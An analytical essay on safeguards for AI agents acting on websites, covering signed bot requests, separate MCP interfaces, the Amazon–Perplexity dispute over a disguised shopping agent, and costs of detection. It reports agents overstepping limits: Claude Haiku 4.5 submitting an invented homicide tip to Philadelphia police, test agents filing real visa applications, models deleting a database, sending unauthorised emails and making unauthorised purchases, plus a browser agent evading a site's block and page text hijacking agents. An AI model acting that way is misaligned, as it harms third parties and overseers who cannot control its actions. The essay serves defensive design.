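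But the signature may not cover what the agent is asking for. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), an earlier draft, requires the agent to sign the destination, the signature's creation and expiry times, and an identifier for the key. The destination can be just the site's name. According to the web-agent company TinyFish, signing the method, path and body is optional. For archive-2, the method and path might contain the words "delete" and "archive-2". If the agent left them unsigned, a program relaying the request could change them and the signature would still pass.

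Signing everything would fix that, but the site would still only know who operates the agent. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) points out that a verified agent "can still be doing something you do not want." The standard also works better for agents on the operator's servers than for agents in a user's browser, because a user can copy a key shipped with the browser.

OpenAI already signs its agents' requests, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which stand between many websites and their visitors, verify signatures (Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*). Amazon's cloud service for running agents signs requests by default. CHEQ, which sells bot protection, reports that Shopify and Google began signing in May and June 2026. But NameOcean's *Beyond Headers and Handshakes* says that Google signs only part of its bot traffic, and Lumar calls the method "still niche on the open web." A site can therefore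 infer very little from a missing signature.

### A separate interface for agents

A service can avoid having to detect agents by building a separate interface for them, such as an MCP server, and applying stricter rules to requests made through it. This fails whenever an agent uses the ordinary interface instead, as an agent with shell access can.

MCP is a widely used interface for agents, but a separate interface isn't necessarily safer. PolicyLayer, which sells controls for MCP tools, lists a tool on Prisma's MCP server that resets a database. According to the tool's description, the model should run it only on development databases and ask the user if in doubt. Prisma's command-line tool blocks resets by agents it recognises, but Prisma's MCP server offers agents the same operation with a written warning.

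### The costs of two sets of rules

Maintaining two interfaces, as Prisma does, adds work to every new feature. The service has to decide how the feature should work for agents, and it needs separate tests, documentation and support. If it forgets to update one side, it creates a gap like the one between Railway's dashboard and its API. Hosting companies don't seem to publish what this work costs.

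False alarms are easier to estimate, though the numbers here are invented. Suppose a service receives a million deletion requests a day, 20,000 from agents and the rest from people and ordinary scripts. Its detector recognises 90% of the agents' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others as coming from agents.

- It correctly flags 0.90 × 20,000 = 18,000 requests.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 980,000 = 9,800 requests.

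About 35% of the flagged requests therefore don't come from agents, even though the detector seems accurate. If the service holds flagged requests for approval, thousands of cleanup scripts stop each day because nobody is there to approve them. The detector also misses 2,000 requests from agents.

Customers who use agents pay for the service too, and stricter rules for agents make it slower for them. Checking a signature adds little delay, and a site can leave that work to a company such as Cloudflare. Waiting for a person's approval takes much longer. An agent that starts a migration in the evening and needs approval for one deletion may sit idle until morning. The approval may also offer little protection, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved many dangerous commands.

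If identified agents get worse treatment, operators have a reason to disguise their agents, which could defeat the whole arrangement. Browsers have disguised themselves for years. Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's user-agent string, and Brave often does something similar, because sites treat unfamiliar browsers differently. Crawlbase (2026), which sells web-scraping tools, notes that Cloudflare began verifying signed bots on July 1, 2025, the same day it started blocking AI crawlers by default and testing a way for sites to charge them. An operator that signs its requests might gain access, but it also becomes easier to charge or exclude.

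### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon noticed the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopping in its customers' accounts in early August 2025. A letter from Amazon's lawyer that October gives the company's account of what followed (Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused Amazon's request to identify the agent, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around the block, and Amazon had to trace the agent and build a defence again. The letter cites "significant costs" but gives no amount.

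Amazon argues that it can't manage security risks from agents it can't see. The risk is real, because hidden text on a web page can hijack an agent that has access to a customer's account. Amazon also says that Comet may miss a better price and doesn't offer customers the option of adding an item to an existing delivery.

Perplexity holds that an agent inherits its user's permissions (Digital Watch, *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*). On this view, a customer who may buy a pack of batteries may also ask software to buy it. Perplexity says that login details stay on the user's computer (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). It told the appeals court that Amazon wants to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" people with ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

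Agents could reduce Amazon's advertising revenue, because sellers pay it to show their products near the top of search results and an agent can ignore those placements. In May 2026 Amazon also began building its own AI assistant into its search bar (Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026)).

Amazon has tried to keep out agents that do give their names. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that it added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name under which ChatGPT fetches live information from websites. Perplexity could expect the same treatment, because the user-agent string it declined to use would have let Amazon "identify and block" its assistant, in the words of Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

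Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and, according to a spokesperson, to "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). None of this proves that the security concerns are a pretext, but a rule meant only to protect customers could admit identified agents under certain conditions, such as having the customer confirm each purchase in Amazon's own app.

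Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused that order and then threw it out on August 4. The court reasoned that Perplexity's Comet assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers (McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

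Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity's servers, so the user can't be acting alone. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs on the user's computer, and that Amazon probably wouldn't be any happier. But the post concedes that a builder could make the browser send requests the user never asked for. So where a request comes from is weak evidence of who directed it.

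The ruling doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. The court ruled only on access under the hacking laws and explicitly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for users, who could now face Amazon's claims themselves.

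In September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon returned to the trial court on September 21 with an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. By then it had also blocked Meta's assistant Muse, which Amazon says doesn't identify itself either. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) points out that Muse had no user-agent string of its own, so Amazon couldn't name it in its published rules for bots. Amazon evidently recognised Muse some other way, because Muse's users saw a pop-up about an unauthorised agent. A large company can find some agents without their cooperation, but few services have Amazon's resources.

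### When one rule is enough

A service that keeps every deleted disk for 48 hours doesn't have to detect whether an agent or a person deleted it, and an agent gains nothing by posing as a person. The delay also helps people. Azarapersi personally ran a Prisma command and lost a live business's database, which a check for agents would not have prevented.

Madden's planned server for Prisma's hosted databases follows the same approach, because it would handle requests from developers and agents alike. It could also first test a change on a copy of the production database, whoever asked for it.

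Equal treatment works less well when the only effective safeguard is one that people wouldn't tolerate. Few office workers would accept a second approval for every email they write, but many might accept it for emails their agent writes. The earlier invented figures show how much this matters. With a recovery period, the hosting company's customers still lost $100,000 a year to mistaken deletions. Suppose the company also requires a person's approval for agents' deletions. If 60% of the mistakes come from agents that use their own tokens, and the approval catches half of those, the extra rule saves

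$100,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = $30,000 a year.

That would barely cover the cost of a second set of rules. For emails sent to the wrong person, the full $1 million a year in the earlier example remains. Letting agents' tokens draft emails but not send them would save $300,000 a year at the same percentages, minus the cost of the time people spend reviewing drafts. Separate rules are therefore most worthwhile for messages, payments and other actions that a service can't undo.

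Separate safeguards for agents work best when the customer wants the agent to be identifiable. A firm that gives its agent a separate token can cap its spending, read a log of what it did and cancel its access without locking out the person it works for. The firm has no reason to disguise the agent as a person, because the firm chose the limits and can change them. Services can strengthen this incentive by offering identified agents useful features, such as a dry run that lists what a deletion would destroy.

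Some agents will still use a person's token, through carelessness or because their builders prefer it. The service will apply its ordinary rules to them, so those rules need to limit the damage an agent can do.

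## Websites and services that were never designed for agents

Most website owners, unlike Amazon, can't afford to look for agents on their sites, and many have never considered that an agent might fill in their forms. An agent that uses such a site gets few of the safeguards that an API or an MCP server can offer.

### Clicking instead of calling an API

An agent uses a website much as a person does. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* (2024) describes a method in which the model interprets a screenshot and proposes an action, such as moving the cursor, clicking or typing. The harness performs the action and takes another screenshot. Some agents work inside the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* advertises one that fills in forms and acts "through your existing browser sessions", so it is logged in wherever the user is.

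Suppose the office manager asks for the storage cleanup again, but this time the agent uses the cloud company's website. A website login usually has no scopes to choose from, so the agent can do whatever the manager can. An API request names its operation, but a browser action may be just a click at a point on the screen, so the harness has to work out which button is there. Websites rarely offer a dry run, so the agent may learn what a button does only by pressing it. The agent can also type a confirmation phrase meant for people, such as "delete me", if the site requires one before a deletion.

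Old business software can be harder still. An accounting program from the 1990s may have no API, and the company that wrote it may no longer exist. But the firm that uses the program controls its own copy, so it can provide most of the safeguards itself. It can back up the data, give the agent a separate account with fewer rights, and try the task on a test copy first. It can't do any of this for a stranger's web form or for an email the agent sends to a stranger under its user's name.

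### The false police tip

The Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about unsolved homicides through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted an invented tip through the site.

In an automated test, Anthropic had a Claude model make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a tip form. The model wrote that it might have information about the case, recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds, from Anthropic's report, that the website gave no description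 of the perpetrator and that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything and making destructive submissions. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A rule against destructive submissions can miss a false tip because the tip adds a record without deleting or overwriting anything, just as MCP's "destructive" label can miss an email to the wrong person.

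Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible because the task asked for examples, but the police had no way to tell an example from a lie. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic accepts that Claude should not have submitted the form.

Police say the fake murder tip went to spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that it never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center for vetting, and ABC News reports that nobody forwarded it to homicide investigators. So the tip stopped before the first review, and no investigator acted on it. Officials didn't explain why it went to spam.

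Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days. The police say the company alerted them on October 7 and met them the next day, while a note in Anthropic's report gives October 8 as the date it shared the finding. Anthropic probably gave notice on October 7 and the details on October 8. It published the report on October 9. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, and it told the police nine days later.

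Anthropic shut down the test and added a validation step for future ones. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic says that this and the other cases in its report "had minimal real-world impact." That seems right for the tip, but only because of what happened at the police department. If an investigator had questioned somebody on that street, a later retraction couldn't have undone it.

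Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas through the US State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department hadn't processed any of them when reviewers found the activity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

### Why the duty moves to the agent builder

Railway sells its API to developers and expects their programs to call it. It has a contract with each customer and can spread the cost of a recovery period across all of them. The Philadelphia police could not spread the cost that way, gained nothing from the model's visit, and had no agreement with Anthropic. They also had no reason in July to expect that a company would test its software by inventing evidence about a murder.

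The police also couldn't have traced the tip afterwards, because it had no name or contact details. Only Anthropic had a record of who had sent it and why. If Anthropic hadn't searched its records, the department would probably never have found out.

The case is unusually simple because Anthropic was the model developer, the agent builder and the customer. A member of the public who uses a browser agent chooses the task and should be responsible for asking it to send something false. But if someone asks for a summary of local crime news and the agent also submits a tip, the user had little chance of preventing it. The builder can see how its agent behaves across many users and can change the harness for every website at once. The builder's terms of service may make the user responsible for everything the agent does, but the police who receive the tip never agreed to those terms.

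Part of this argument will weaken, because after the headlines in October police departments can hardly say they have never heard of agents filling in forms. But they still gain nothing from false submissions and can't change the software that sends them. The argument is also weaker for a large shop that knows about agents, earns money from its visitors and has agreed terms of use with each account holder.

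### What the builder can do before a form goes out

The safest starting point is to treat every submission to an unfamiliar site as irreversible unless the builder or the user knows otherwise. The harness can do this without understanding the site because browsers, by convention, fetch pages with GET requests and send most forms with POST requests. The harness can let the agent fetch pages freely and hold each POST request until somebody approves it.

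This rule holds some harmless requests and misses some that have real effects, because some sites use POST for a search and others unsubscribe a visitor who opens a link. A builder can add exceptions for sites it has checked. The rule would probably have held the police tip, even if nobody had thought of police websites beforehand.

A person then has to decide whether to release the form. The prompt should show what is being sent and where, because "Send this witness statement to the Philadelphia police?" is much harder to approve out of habit than "Allow click?" In an automated test, nobody is there to answer, so the harness should refuse by default. An automatic reviewer could handle routine forms, but it needs to check whether the text is true as well as whether the user permitted the submission, since a user who asks an agent to "try out this page" has arguably allowed it to submit the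 form but not to invent a sighting.

A builder can also delay outgoing messages. An agent using webmail can write a draft and leave it for the user to send. Web forms are harder to delay, because the second page of a form may not appear until the agent has sent the first, and many forms contain a hidden code that expires. The harness can usually hold only the last step, and only briefly. A delay helps only if somebody reviews the message or form before it is sent. If Anthropic had held the tip for a week, it would still have gone out 65 days before anyone at the company noticed it.

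Builders can test agents on copies of websites, where submitting a form has no real effect. Anthropic has moved some of its evaluations offline, according to Bot Mutiny. But Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that the agents submitted incomplete visa applications to the real site after their practice environments failed to load. If that is right, a copy protects the real site only if the builder also blocks the agent's access to it.

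Copies also go out of date, and making them takes work. With less work, testers can let the agent read the live page while they intercept whatever it sends and return an imitation "thank you" page. Anthropic could have kept testing on randomly selected pages this way, though it would have learned less about how real sites respond.

Finally, a builder can restrict where the agent may act. The agent could read any page but submit forms only on sites that the user has named or the builder has checked. Most people want a browser agent because it can go anywhere, so limiting all browsing to a short list of sites would make it much less useful. The builder could also require a person's approval in every mode before the agent contacts police tip lines, emergency services or courts, since few users will need it to do so unattended.

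### How current agents handle purchases, messages and forms

The best published measurements cover purchases and messages. Under OpenAI's confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost perfectly on tests of both, but GPT-6 Astra still made some unauthorised transactions in simulated workplaces.

Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that deleted PocketOS's database, also sent emails without permission during tests, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

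Web forms don't fit neatly into these categories. A form can place an order, send a message, start a legal process or sign someone up for a newsletter, and the button may say "Submit" for all of them. If a policy names payments and messages, the model still has to decide whether submitting a tip form counts as sending a message. The instructions in Anthropic's test had the same weakness. They listed several kinds of dangerous action, and the model found one that wasn't on the list. A policy that requires confirmation for every form except listed harmless ones would fail more safely but would cause more interruptions.

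Some of the checking remains with the user. For tasks such as entering vendor details, Anthropic's guide *automate repetitive web tasks* advises people to include a phrase like "flag any information that needs verification" in the request. Claude then points out incomplete or suspicious fields before they submit the work. This is good advice for someone who knows the vendors, but it would be more reliable if the harness added this instruction every time, since the people most likely to forget the phrase are also likely to forget to check.

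### Public forms get false input anyway

A police department that invites tips from strangers will receive false ones, because people lie, misremember and play jokes, and spam programs fill in any form they find. On this view, a tip invented by an agent is no different, and the police have to check every tip before acting on it.

Much of this is true. The police have a duty to the people named in tips to verify those tips, and an agent builder's carelessness doesn't reduce that duty. One false tip in the spam folder did almost no harm.

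The objection does not justify adding to the problem. People have always made false calls to fire brigades, but a company that made them by accident would still have to stop. The department said its safeguards "do not diminish the seriousness" of an AI system posing as someone with knowledge of a homicide.

The volume of agent activity matters too. In a made-up example, a police tip line receives 1,000 genuine tips a year, plus 200 false ones that get past its filter. If agents send another 2,000 false tips and the filter stops 90% of them, 200 more get through, and investigators have twice as many false leads to check. The department could tighten the filter to stop 99% of the agents' tips, letting through only 20. But if the stricter filter also discards 3% of the genuine tips, the police lose 30 a year, any of which might have solved a case.

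Text written by agents is also harder to filter than ordinary spam. The invented tip named the right street and contained no advertising or links. Since nobody has explained why it went to spam, other departments can't assume their filters would catch a similar tip.

### What site owners can do, and who pays

Site owners still have some cheap options, although most of them inconvenience honest visitors or stop only some mistakes.

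| Measure | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation link sent by email | Forms with missing or invented addresses | Rules out anonymous tips; an agent with access to the mailbox can click it |
| Review page before the final submission | Errors that are visible once the whole entry is on screen | An agent can click through it |
| Holding period before staff act | Mistakes that the sender notices in time | Unsuitable for urgent reports |
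| Cancellation link on the "thank you" page | Orders and bookings made by mistake | Somebody has to notice the mistake |
| Notice that the form is not for tests | Agents that read and follow page text | Only a hint |
| Limit on submissions from one address | Floods of forms | A single false tip gets through |

Some services have a holding period by accident. The visa applications sat in a queue, so Anthropic could report them before the State Department had processed any. A shop that waits half an hour before packing an order gets the same benefit for very little money.

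Confirmation links suit newsletters and bookings but not tip lines, where a witness may be afraid to leave an email address. Vetting each tip before acting on it is the better safeguard for the police, and the department already had a place to do this.

Unless the present arrangement changes, site owners will pay for these measures, and in Philadelphia that means taxpayers. This is also the more expensive approach. If a million small websites each spent $100 on protection, the total would be $100 million, while ten agent builders could each spend $1 million on checks before submission, or $10 million in all. These figures are invented too, and the builders' checks would miss some mistakes, but the checks would also protect sites that don't exist yet and owners who never learn about the problem.

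Companies that sell form software could reduce the burden on site owners. Many small sites use the same few form builders, so one company could add a review page or a cancellation link for thousands of owners at once. Because these companies have paying customers, it is more reasonable to expect safeguards from them than from the owner of a single contact page.

Agent builders can at least pay to find and report their own mistakes. They can search their logs for forms that agents shouldn't have sent, tell the owners promptly and publish an address where owners can ask about a suspicious submission. Anthropic has built software that blocked all the cases in its report in the company's own test, according to Bot Mutiny. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result doesn't show how many new ones the software would catch. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation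 that works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure and called for independent verification.

After the visa applications and the police tip became public, the White House demanded that AI companies report such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026). Cross says the demand covers unauthorised agent behaviour in general and that the White House called it "not optional." Reporting an incident is far easier for a builder than preventing every mistake, and it may be the only way the owner of a web form learns that an agent has used it.
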